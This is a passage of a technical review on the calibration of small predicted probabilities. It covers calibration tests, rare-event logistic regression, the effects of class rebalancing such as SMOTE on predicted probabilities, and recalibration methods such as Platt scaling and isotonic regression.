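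The researchers applied the test to a large breast cancer study to see how common genetic variants combine. One model added the variants' effects on absolute risk, and the data clearly contradicted it. The other added their effects on the logarithm of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the odds, and it fitted very well, even at the extremes. This result supports the second way of combining genetic effects. It cannot by itself show that the overall level of the risks was right, because the study's designers chose how many women with and without cancer to include.

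Soave and Strug (2018), in *Testing Calibration of Cox Survival Models at Extremes of Event Risk*, adapted the idea to data in which people are followed for different lengths of time. They divide people into 11 groups by predicted risk, subtract each group's expected number of events from its observed number, and scale the differences so that all groups vary equally by chance. They then average the squares of these scaled differences over the lowest and highest groups, over the two lowest and two highest, and so on towards the middle. The test statistic is the largest of these averages, and they calculate its p-value by simulation.

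In simulations, the new test wrongly rejected correct models about 5% of the time, as intended. When a model left out the interaction between one gene and an environmental exposure, the new test usually detected the problem more often than the standard test, which covers all groups at once. When a model left out ten interactions and the exposure itself, the two tests did about equally well. The standard test did slightly better for some of the largest missing interactions, probably because these distort predictions across the whole scale.

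Their real-data example was a model of diabetes in 1,330 people with cystic fibrosis, 203 (15%) of whom had developed it. The new test gave a p-value of 0.047 and the standard test 0.21. This is modest evidence of miscalibration, and it is of little use for judging small probabilities, because diabetes was not rare in these patients and the large deviations were in the higher-risk groups. The model overestimated risk in the highest group.

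Another limitation, which matters at the low end, is that the test checks only the differences between people's predicted risks, not their overall level. It would not detect the error if a model gave everyone in a new population ten times the correct risk. Checking whether "1 in 1,000" really means 1 in 1,000 still requires an observed-to-expected ratio.

### Cutoff Calibration Error

A p-value shows whether an error is likely to be real, not how much harm it would do. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, looked for a measure that analysts can estimate reliably and that also limits the harm from bad decisions. Their Cutoff Calibration Error is

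Δ = sup_I | E[(Y − f) · 1{f ∈ I}] |,

where f is the forecast, I is any interval of forecasts and 1{f ∈ I} is 1 when the forecast lies in that interval and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the largest total error over any interval, as a share of all cases. The range of the cumulative plot is an estimate of it.

The guarantee applies to someone who acts whenever the forecast is at least τ, and who loses τ from a false alarm and 1 − τ from a missed event. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this person's average loss is at most 2Δ above the lowest average loss possible if the forecasts were first rescaled in any way that keeps their order. They exclude rescalings that change the order because these can lead to absurd rules, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

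Some reasonable-looking measures, such as the distance from calibration, don't offer this guarantee. Suppose an event happens in 75% of cases, and a model gives slightly more than 0.75 to every case in which it will not happen and slightly less than 0.75 to every case in which it will. A constant forecast of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, and these forecasts are very close to it, so their distance from calibration is almost zero. Yet someone who acts only when the forecast is above 0.75 would make the wrong choice every time. The Cutoff Calibration Error is about 0.19, which is large enough to reveal the problem.

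For small probabilities, however, the guarantee can be too loose to be useful. In the million-case example, Δ is 0.00089, so the extra loss is at most 0.0018. With a threshold τ of 0.0005, following the model gives an average loss of 0.00099 per case, about twice the 0.00050 from acting on every case, yet the difference is well within the guarantee. More generally, the average loss from acting on every case is never more than τ, so the guarantee only helps if Δ is well below τ/2.

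The Cutoff Calibration Error also limits the average error within a band of forecasts. If the Cutoff Calibration Error is at most d and the band contains a share s of all cases, the average error in the band is at most d/s. With d = 0.001 and a band that holds a tenth of the cases, the average error could be as large as 0.01, which is several times the forecasts themselves if the band is around 0.002. If the band holds only one case in 1,000, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing because no probability can be wrong by more than 1. Narrow bands around a decision threshold may contain very few cases, even when most cases are at the low end, so the limit may be too loose to be useful there.

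### Forecasts of extreme quantities

Some forecasts give a probability distribution for an amount, such as tomorrow's rainfall, rather than a single probability for a yes-or-no event. The tail of the distribution contains the small probabilities of extreme amounts. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes two checks of the tail above a high threshold t.

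The occurrence ratio is the number of times the amount exceeded t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities that it would. It is an observed-to-expected ratio and should be close to 1. The severity check tests whether, in the cases above t, the excess was as large as the forecast implied. For instance, on a tenth of the days with more than 15 mm of rain, the excess should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution for such days. Formally, both properties should hold more and more closely as t rises towards the largest possible value.

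Allen and colleagues tested four ways of forecasting rain one day ahead at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements. The highest threshold they tested, 15 mm, is exceeded on about 1 day in 200. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, so they gave zero probability to any amount that none of the runs reached. Smoothing these forecasts improved their calibration in the tail but did not fully correct it.

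The other two methods fitted a statistical distribution to past forecasts and measurements. One used a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows for a heavier tail. Both were much better calibrated overall than the raw forecasts, but the logistic forecasts gave far too little probability to heavy rain, while the extreme value forecasts were about right. Yet the logistic forecasts did about 1% better on the overall score. That score is equivalent to adding up the Brier scores for every possible rainfall threshold, so it shares the Brier score's insensitivity to small probabilities.

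The extreme value forecasts did not pass every formal test. At 15 mm, the p-value was 0.83 for severity but 0.04 for occurrence, and at 5 and 10 mm the p-value for severity was 0.01 or less. These tests assume that all pairs are independent, but nearby stations often have heavy rain on the same day, so the p-values make the evidence against the forecasts look stronger than it is. The other three methods had p-values of practically zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. It seems safe to conclude that the extreme value forecasts were much better than the others in the tail, though they may not have been perfect.

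Scoring the forecasts only on the days when heavy rain fell would favour alarmists. Suppose that a flood has a true probability of 1% every day, and that one forecaster always states 1% while another always states 50%. In 1,000 days there will be about ten floods. On those ten days, the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.98 and the alarmist's is 0.25, which is much better because lower scores are better. Over all 1,000 days, the first forecaster does better, scoring 0.0099 against the alarmist's 0.25.

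Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The severity check has a similar problem, because it also uses only cases in which the extreme event happened. A forecaster who doubled the probability of exceeding each amount above t would pass this check, since the relative chances of a moderate and a huge excess would stay the same. The occurrence ratio would show the exaggeration, because it would be one half. In general, a check of small probabilities should include all cases or select them by their forecasts, not by their outcomes.

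### Brier scores split by outcome

The same problem affects the split Brier score that Wallace and Dahabreh used when they reported hidden underestimation of rare classes. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* writes its two parts as

α = average of (1 − p)² over events,
β = average of p² over non-events.

If π is the base rate, the ordinary Brier score is πα + (1 − π)β.

A high α does not by itself indicate underestimation. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, a perfect forecast of 0.001 still gets an α of 0.998. α can be lowered only by raising the forecasts for cases that turn out to be events, and a model that cannot identify those cases in advance can lower it by raising all its forecasts. The table shows what happens in the million-case example.

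| Forecasts | α (events) | β (non-events) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.759 | 0.00032 | 0.00259 |
| 0.0001 instead of 0.001 for the large group | 0.759 | 0.00032 | 0.00259 |
| Every true risk doubled | 0.571 | 0.00129 | 0.00299 |
| 1 for every case | 0 | 1 | 0.997 |

Doubling every forecast improves α by a quarter, even though it makes every forecast wrong. Underestimating the probability tenfold for most of the cases hardly changes α. Reading α together with β gives some protection, since β quadruples when the forecasts double, but β is still so small that a reader could easily dismiss it.

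A more basic objection is that a measure that does not depend on the base rate cannot measure calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* shows that α and β do not depend on it, as long as the forecasts for events and for non-events keep the same distributions. This is useful for comparing populations. But if a disease became half as common and nothing else changed, a calibrated model's small forecasts would all be about twice as high as they should be, and α and β would not change.

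Wallace and Dahabreh may still be right that models trained on few events underestimate rare classes. Showing this requires comparing forecasts with the number of events, for example with observed-to-expected ratios, because even perfect forecasts would get a high score on the events alone.

### Opposite errors in different kinds of case

A model with a perfect reliability diagram can still make serious errors. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 0.001 to each of 100,000 people, half of whom have a true risk of 0.0002 and half a true risk of 0.0018. There will be about 100 events, as forecast, so the model is calibrated. But its estimate is five times the true risk for the first group and about 56% of the true risk for the second. If the groups are known, for instance from people's ages, an analyst can compute the ratio of observed to expected events for each, but often nobody knows which groups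 to look for.

*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding hidden regions of miscalibration. A neural network learns to map cases so that those with similar errors are close together. The method then estimates the error at each point by averaging y − p, the outcome minus the estimated probability, over neighbouring cases. A penalty keeps the network from isolating single cases, whose errors would be mostly chance. The researchers check the results on cases not used in training.

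A test of the method used 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters, with forecasts that were too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. The errors largely cancelled on the overall reliability diagram. The method was not given the clusters, but its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

They then applied it to 12 language models on four sets of questions, covering medicine, general knowledge and which of two answers a person would prefer. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and question set, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the larger models had more variation of this kind.

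These results concern confidence across the whole scale, not small probabilities specifically. The method as used would also miss most errors at the low end, because it counted a region as miscalibrated only if the estimated error was above 0.05. It would not flag a forecast of 0.0001 for a true risk of 0.01. A version for rare events would have to look for large ratios between the true risk and the forecast instead. Each region would also need enough events, which is much harder to achieve when the whole data set has only a few dozen.

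### Prices of unlikely outcomes

Prediction markets provide many small probabilities with known outcomes. On Kalshi, a US market, a contract pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 5 cents suggests a probability of about 5%. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices of contracts that traded between 2021 and April 2025. About a third of the prices were 10 cents or less.

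Prices predicted outcomes fairly well overall, but unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias, after a similar one in horse-race betting. The gap at the low end looks small on a plot of win rates against prices, but it is large as a share of the price. In the paper's example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% of its price on average, while a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only 3%.

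The paper fits a straight line to the difference between outcome and price. For contracts that pay if an event happens, the line implies that those priced at 5 cents win about 3.4% of the time. The bias appeared at every level of trading volume, so it was not limited to thinly traded markets.

Bürgi and colleagues see some evidence that the bias was weakening in 2025, because the fitted line was flatter that year. But the bias does not seem to have weakened for cheap contracts on an event happening. On the fitted lines, the shortfall for a 5-cent contract was about 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in 2025. The improvement was in expensive contracts on an event happening, where the opposite bet was cheap.

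It is unclear how much of this bias comes from traders misjudging probabilities. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that fees on winnings also make prices differ from probabilities, while fees charged equally to both sides of a contract do not. Kalshi's fee fits neither case exactly, because its formula gave the same fee at 5 and 95 cents but only the trader who accepted an offer had to pay it. The bias also appears in returns before fees and among traders who paid no fees.

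These prices provide almost no information about probabilities below 1 in 100. Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so a contract on an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance costs at least a hundred times its expected payout. Extending the fitted line downwards doesn't help, because it already implies a win rate below zero at 1 cent.

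## What does training on rare outcomes do to a model's probabilities?

When events are rare, a model may have too few of them to learn from, which makes its small probabilities unreliable. Many practitioners alter the training data so that events look more common, but this often harms the probabilities more than the shortage did.

### Logistic regression with few events

Logistic regression is the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. It assumes that the log-odds of the event, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the predictors. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the intercept and weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. King and Zeng (2001) warned in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of events such as wars, which are dozens to thousands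 of times rarer than non-events.

A model without predictors is enough to show where the bias comes from. If k of n cases are events, maximum likelihood estimates the probability as k/n. This is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. Suppose that a sample should contain 10 events. A sample that happens to have 5 halves the estimate, while one that has 15 raises it by only half, so the low samples pull the average logarithm down. If the true probability is p, the average error in the log-odds is approximately

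(p − 0.5) / (np(1 − p)).

For small p this is about −1/(2np), and np is the expected number of events. The share of events hardly matters:

| Cases | Expected events | Share of events | Average error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | −0.049 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | −0.050 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | −0.0005 |

Allison, in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, likewise attributes the problem to the small number of events, not their rarity as such. Probabl's machine-learning tutorial *Imbalanced classification* gives the rule of thumb that a model trained on fewer than 1,000 events will have the usual problems of a small data set. A million cases with an event rate of 2.5% contain 25,000 events, which is plenty.

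An error of −0.05 in the log-odds makes the odds only about 5% too low. Predictors add to the error, because maximum likelihood also tends to exaggerate their weights when events are few. The predicted probabilities still add up to the number of events in the training data, but the lowest ones tend to be too low and the highest too high.

King and Zeng's correction uses the fitted model to estimate the bias in the intercept and weights, then subtracts it. They also propose adjusting the predicted probabilities to allow for uncertainty in the weights. In a model without predictors, fitted to n cases with k events, the first step adds about 1/(2k) to the log-odds, which is equivalent to about half an event. The second step adds about another half, so the final estimate is close to (k + 1)/n. With 10 expected events, that is 10% too high on average. An estimate that is unbiased in log-odds is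 biased as a probability, which is what calibration concerns.

### Firth's penalized likelihood

Firth's method, from 1993, builds the correction into the fitting. It chooses the coefficients β (the intercept and weights) that maximize

ln L(β) + ½ ln det I(β),

where L is the likelihood and I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The added term is largest when the predicted probabilities are near one half, so it holds the coefficients back from extreme values. PREMA's *Predicting Rare Events More Accurately*, the description of a research project, lists several studies that confirmed the reduction in bias. The method also gives finite weights when a predictor separates all events from all non-events, a situation in which maximum likelihood breaks down. Allison sees a case for always using penalized likelihood, whatever the sample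 size.

*Firth’s logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that the method biases predicted probabilities towards one half, and that the bias is worse when events are rarer. Without predictors, the estimate from k events in n cases is (k + ½)/(n + 1), as if the data contained one extra case that counted as half an event. With predictors, if all the probabilities are small, the forecasts add up to about half an event too many for each coefficient, including the intercept. A model with 10 predictors and an intercept, fitted to data with 25 events, would therefore forecast about 30.5 events, giving an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.82.

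The simpler of two known fixes, FLIC, keeps Firth's weights but refits the intercept by maximum likelihood, so that the forecasts again add up to the observed number of events. The other, FLAC, treats Firth's penalty as a set of artificial cases added to the data, and gives these cases an extra variable that stops them from raising the forecasts for real ones. Puhr and colleagues found that both fixes give unbiased probabilities on average, and that both are more accurate than Firth's method for given values of the predictors. FLAC slightly biases the weights but reduces their mean squared error. The R package *logistf* includes both.

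### Why people rebalance their data

A classifier that minimizes its overall error rate can ignore rare events and still look accurate. Practitioners therefore often rebalance the training data, usually until events and non-events are equally common. The main methods are:

- Random undersampling, which discards non-events at random.
- Random oversampling, which repeats randomly chosen events.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), which creates artificial events. It takes a real event and one of its nearest neighbours among the other events, usually one of the five nearest, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them.
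- Class weights, which leave the data alone but make errors on events count for more during training.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34,416 works had cited the original SMOTE paper by November 2026, half of them from outside computer science.

Much of the problem that rebalancing is meant to solve comes from classifying cases with a cut-off of 0.5. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues trained logistic regression models to recognize malignant ovarian tumours, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model trained without rebalancing had a sensitivity of only 31% and a false positive rate of 4%. Rebalancing raised the sensitivity to around 70% and the false positive rate to roughly a quarter.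 Lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had much the same effect without changing its probabilities.

### How rebalancing shifts the probabilities

Undersampling changes how common events are, but not what events and non-events look like. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the frequencies of the characteristics x among events and non-events, and let π be the real base rate. By Bayes' rule, the real odds of an event are

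p/(1 − p) = [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] × [π/(1 − π)].

If the share of events in the training data is ρ, a model fitted to those data learns the same expression with ρ in place of π. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log-odds from the model − real log-odds = ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] − ln[π/(1 − π)].

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so rebalancing shifts every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale. An analyst who knows both base rates can subtract the shift.

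Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of events and non-events gives a case a probability of 0.9, and the real base rate is 0.001. The model's odds are 9 to 1. To make the classes equal, someone kept only one in every 999 non-events, so the real odds are 9 to 999, and the corrected probability is about 0.009. Other forecasts shrink in the same way:

| Model's probability | Corrected probability |
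|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 |

A user who applied a decision threshold of 0.01 to the uncorrected probabilities would act on every case with a real risk above about 1 in 100,000.

### Where the formula holds and where it fails

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues ran simulations whose results fit the formula closely. Their 24 scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 predictors and event rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. In each scenario, they fitted models to 2,000 training sets and tested them on 100,000 new cases. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every forecast's log-odds to make the overall level right. It is 0 for a calibrated model and negative if the forecasts are too high. Without rebalancing, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. With any of the three resampling methods and an event rate of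 1%, it was −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 that the formula implies. An intercept of −4.5 means that the forecast odds were about 90 times too high.

These were all logistic regressions. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for other models. It retrained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without rebalancing to classes of equal size, and tested them on held-out data. The table compares some of the resulting calibration intercepts with those the formula implies. Gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is a popular version, combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

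| Outcome and model | Event rate | Formula | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

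The formula is about right for undersampling in all three rows, but for SMOTE it works only with logistic regression. Subtracting the full shift from the SMOTE model in the last row would make its forecasts far too low.

Zewen Liu tested the formula on SMOTE in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, using gradient boosting on five public data sets. The correction raised the average ECE from 0.090 to 0.096 and more than doubled the error on one data set. The formula's derivation requires f₁ and f₀ to stay the same. Liu argues that SMOTE changes f₁(x), because the artificial events lie between real ones and have a different distribution.

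This is true, but it may not be the whole explanation. Random oversampling only repeats real events, so it should leave f₁ roughly unchanged, yet the formula also fails for it in the last row of the table. It probably fails there because a flexible model can fit the repeated events very closely without raising its forecasts much elsewhere. Liu's results for class weights are consistent with this. The weights raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, although in theory they cause the same shift as undersampling. Since Liu tried the formula only on SMOTE models, the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

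Even for undersampling, the formula assumes that the model has learned f₁(x)/f₀(x) correctly. Zuo (2017), in *Calibration for Stratified Classification Models*, points out that real models are nearly always somewhat wrong, and that changing the mix of training cases changes which errors remain after fitting. The model may then rank cases differently, and a uniform shift cannot restore the order. Still, the correction is much better than nothing. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* tested a correction for models trained on balanced data, both in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. Calibration was very poor without the correction and generally better with it.

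### What rebalancing gains and what it costs

There is no sign that rebalancing makes logistic regression much better at telling events from non-events, which might have justified having to correct the probabilities afterwards. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, the median AUC without rebalancing was never lower than with it. Undersampling often reduced the AUC because it discards data. With 2,500 cases and an event rate of 1%, it leaves about 25 events and 25 non-events, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 predictors then often failed to produce a usable fit.

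Rebalancing sometimes helps other kinds of model. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%. In each, they tested six learning algorithms with four kinds of resampling and with none. In their main scenario with a 2% event rate, the training sets had about 1,800 cases and 36 events. Undersampling raised the median AUC of support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes, from 0.71 to 0.84. It raised that of random forests from 0.78 to 0.82, but lowered that of XGBoost from 0.82 to 0.79. None of these results beat plain logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.84 without rebalancing. However, the simulated data suited logistic regression, and it may do less well on real data.

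On real data, Andersen and colleagues found almost no gains. Oversampling changed the AUC by −0.002 on average, undersampling by −0.004 and SMOTE by −0.01. The one clear exception was a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. Its data set was the largest, with 3.7 million measurements, and had the rarest outcome, at 1.85%, so rebalancing may help more in such cases than the averages suggest. But undersampling also raised the model's Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118, much worse than the score of about 0.018 that a constant forecast of zero would get.

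Across all the data sets, rebalancing raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The true effect on models not already rebalanced may be slightly larger, because the original training procedure for one of the supposedly unbalanced models, for cardiovascular death, had probably already weighted the classes. That model had an intercept of −3.30, close to what the formula implies for a model trained on equal classes.

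Andersen and colleagues suggest that a milder ratio, such as one event to four non-events, might distort the probabilities less. By the formula, it would, but not by enough, since at a base rate of 0.001 the odds would still be about 250 times too high, compared with 999 times for a one-to-one ratio.

Overestimates of this size change decisions. In the ovarian tumour study, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at decision thresholds of 0.3 and above, so using them to select women for specialist surgery would have been worse than selecting nobody. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also reject Wallace and Dahabreh's claim that undersampling improves the probabilities of rare events, because the claim relies on a Brier score calculated only for the events, which rewards overestimates.

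The most dramatic figure comes from Liu's study, in which undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a yeast data set with 2,417 cases, of which only 34 (1.4%) were events. SMOTE raised it to 0.019. Liu attributes the undersampling result mainly to the tiny training sets of about 50 cases, because a model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had almost the same error, 0.397. But undersampling also produces a balanced random sample, so this comparison cannot show whether the small training set or the shift in the base rate matters more. The shift could explain the error by itself. If nearly all the forecasts were too high, an ECE of 0.395 means that the average forecast was about 0.41, and a model that has learned little from a training set with equal classes will give most cases a probability near one half.

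Developers may not notice that their forecasts are inflated if they also rebalance the test data. From a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% resample the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. Events are then as common in the test set as in the training set, so a calibration check would compare the inflated forecasts with an equally inflated event rate.

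### Does recalibration repair the damage?

Liu concludes that a single recalibration step removes the damage. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration often did not restore good calibration. Their different methods probably explain much of the disagreement.

Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept. This makes the average forecast right, but it does nothing about forecasts that are too spread out. The calibration slope measures the spread. It is the number by which to multiply the forecasts' log-odds to match the outcomes, so 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the forecasts are too extreme. These were the median slopes in the scenario with a 2% event rate, and adjusting the intercept left them unchanged:

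| Algorithm | No rebalancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With a slope of 0.22, two patients whose forecast odds differ by a factor of 100 have real odds that differ by less than a factor of three. Even after the average forecast is corrected, the smallest forecasts from such a model will be far too small. But undersampling improved the slope for support vector machines and random forests, and these were among the few cases in which a rebalanced and recalibrated model was slightly better than an untouched one.

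Liu used Platt scaling, which adjusts the slope as well as the intercept, and isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. For the SMOTE models, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.021 and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025, both below the 0.052 of the models without rebalancing. Platt scaling would quite plausibly also have corrected many of the slopes in the table.

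Liu's study is much weaker evidence about small probabilities, because in four of its five data sets 24% to 35% of cases were events. Events were rare only in the yeast data, where the ECE after recalibration was 0.004 to 0.006. But always forecasting zero would also give a low ECE there, 0.014, and 34 events are too few to show whether the smallest forecasts were right. Liu also recalibrated only the SMOTE models, not the undersampled ones, which had the worst errors.

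Liu also did not recalibrate the models trained without rebalancing, so the results do not show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone. SMOTE raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, an improvement in ranking that might have justified using it, but the AUC fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because the method set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration.

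Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that adjusting the intercept corrected the average forecast of their logistic regressions in nearly every scenario. They still consider rebalancing and then recalibrating worth the effort only if rebalancing improves discrimination, which it did not in their study.

A better reason to undersample is to save money on data collection. R-bloggers' *Bias Adjustment for Rare Events Logistic Regression in R* explains that King and Zeng recommended it for this purpose, provided that the analysis then weights the cases to correct for the undersampling. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 events and 999,000 non-events, and studies all the events but only 10,000 of the non-events. If the predictors have modest effects, leaving out the rest makes the variance of their estimated coefficients only about 10% larger, because precision depends mainly on the number of events.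 The researcher also knows exactly what share of the non-events is missing, so they can correct the probabilities with the shift formula.

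## Can a finished model's small probabilities be corrected?

The shift formula corrects a model when someone knows how the mix of training cases differs from reality. More often nobody knows why the forecasts are wrong, so the correction has to come from new outcomes. In recalibration, an analyst collects cases that the model did not train on and uses their outcomes to fit a second, simpler model that corrects the original forecasts. More flexible methods can correct more kinds of error, but they need more events, which are scarce where the predicted probabilities are small.

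### Changing only the intercept

The simplest method adds one constant to the log-odds of every forecast, so that the forecasts add up to the observed number of events. This multiplies all the odds by the same number. If all the forecasts are small, 30 events are enough to estimate that number to within a factor of about 1.4.

This is the right correction when all the odds are wrong by the same factor, as they are after undersampling. Otherwise it can make some forecasts worse. In the million-case example, the forecasts add up to 2,099 events but 2,990 occur, so the method multiplies the odds by 1.58. The forecast of 0.0001 rises to 0.00016, which is still six times too low, and the forecast of 0.2, which was correct, rises to 0.28.

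### Platt scaling

Platt scaling also adjusts how spread out the forecasts are. On the log-odds scale, it fits a straight line:

new log-odds = c + a × old log-odds.

Setting c = 0 and a = 1 leaves the forecasts unchanged. In the million-case example, c = −0.41 and a = 0.71 correct both groups exactly, because a line can pass through any two points.

With more than two groups, a single line may not fit them all. Suppose the recalibration data contain four groups of 10,000 cases, with forecasts of 0.0001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. The three higher forecasts are correct, but the true risk in the lowest group is 0.001. If events occur exactly at the true rates, the lowest group has 10 events and the other three have 4,100 in total. Platt scaling then raises the lowest forecast only to 0.00013, because a line that came closer to 0.001 would fit the other groups worse, and they have nearly all the events.

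Some software fits the line to the probabilities themselves instead of their log-odds. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *CalArena*, a large comparison of recalibration methods, and noted that the popular Python library scikit-learn uses the raw probabilities. That is a bad choice for small probabilities, because 0.0001 and 0.001 are almost equal on that scale. If an analyst fitted this version to the million-case example, it would correct both groups, but it would also turn every other forecast below 0.001 into about 0.001. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) also points out that this version cannot leave already well-calibrated forecasts unchanged.

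### Beta calibration

Beta calibration has three parameters:

new log-odds = c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p),

where p is the old forecast and a and b are not negative. If a = b, this is Platt scaling. Silva Filho and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method can leave good forecasts alone, but warn that it can produce only certain shapes of curve, so a badly miscalibrated model may need something more flexible.

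The extra parameter does little at the low end. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so the new odds are close to e^c × p^a, which is again a straight line on a logarithmic plot. What b adds is freedom at the upper end, so that the larger forecasts have less influence on the line for the small ones. In the four-group example, this helps somewhat:

| Method | New forecast for the lowest group (true risk 0.001) | New forecast for the next group (true risk 0.01) |
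|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Intercept only | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Platt scaling | 0.00013 | 0.011 |
| Beta calibration | 0.00024 | 0.013 |

### Binning and isotonic regression

Binning replaces each forecast with the share of events in its bin. Ten bins of equal width would put the two lowest groups in the same bin and give both a probability of 0.0055, which is about five times the true risk for one and about half of it for the other. Bins with equal numbers of cases can keep the groups apart. The lowest group would then get 0.001 on average, but with only about 10 events, the estimate could by chance fall anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.0017. If a bin is expected to contain one event, there is a 37% chance that it contains none and gets a probability of zero.

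Isotonic regression uses the data to set the bins. It sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case's outcome, 0 or 1, as the estimate for that case. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, the method merges the two groups of cases and averages the outcomes across both. It repeats this until the estimates never fall as the forecast rises. The result is a staircase in which the height of each step is the share of events among its cases.

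The lowest step in isotonic regression is usually exactly zero, because every case that scores below the lowest-scoring event has an outcome of 0. Suppose the model is later used on the same population until as many events have occurred as were in the recalibration data. The lowest-scoring event overall is equally likely to be in either set, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one later event had a forecast of zero. With ten times as many later events, the chance is about 91%. In *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012), isotonic regression had an infinite log score in every experiment, because it gave a probability of zero to the actual outcome of at least one test case.

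The practical damage is often small, because in a later data set of equal size only about one event on average would fall on the zero step. But someone who relies on a forecast of zero will not act at any threshold, which could be disastrous if a single missed event is serious enough.

In *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) avoid zeros with Laplace smoothing, which usually adds one artificial event and one artificial non-event to each step. A step with 1,000 cases and no events then gets an estimate of 1/1,002. This is reasonable if the true risk is around 0.001, since about 1,000 cases would then come before the first event on average. But a step may be much shorter by chance, and one with 50 cases and no events would get 1/52, or 0.019.

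Venn-Abers prediction is another solution. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, describe a fast version that runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, first treating it as a non-event and then as an event. This gives a lower probability p₀ and an upper one p₁, which *CalArena* combines as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose a new case scores just below 999 cases without events, and events are more common above those. Then p₀ is 0, p₁ is 1/1,000 and the combined forecast is just under 0.001. Vovk and colleagues prove that whichever of the two matches the actual outcome is perfectly calibrated, if all the cases come from the same population. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, and even a gap as small as the one between 0 and 0.001 matters when a decision threshold lies inside it.

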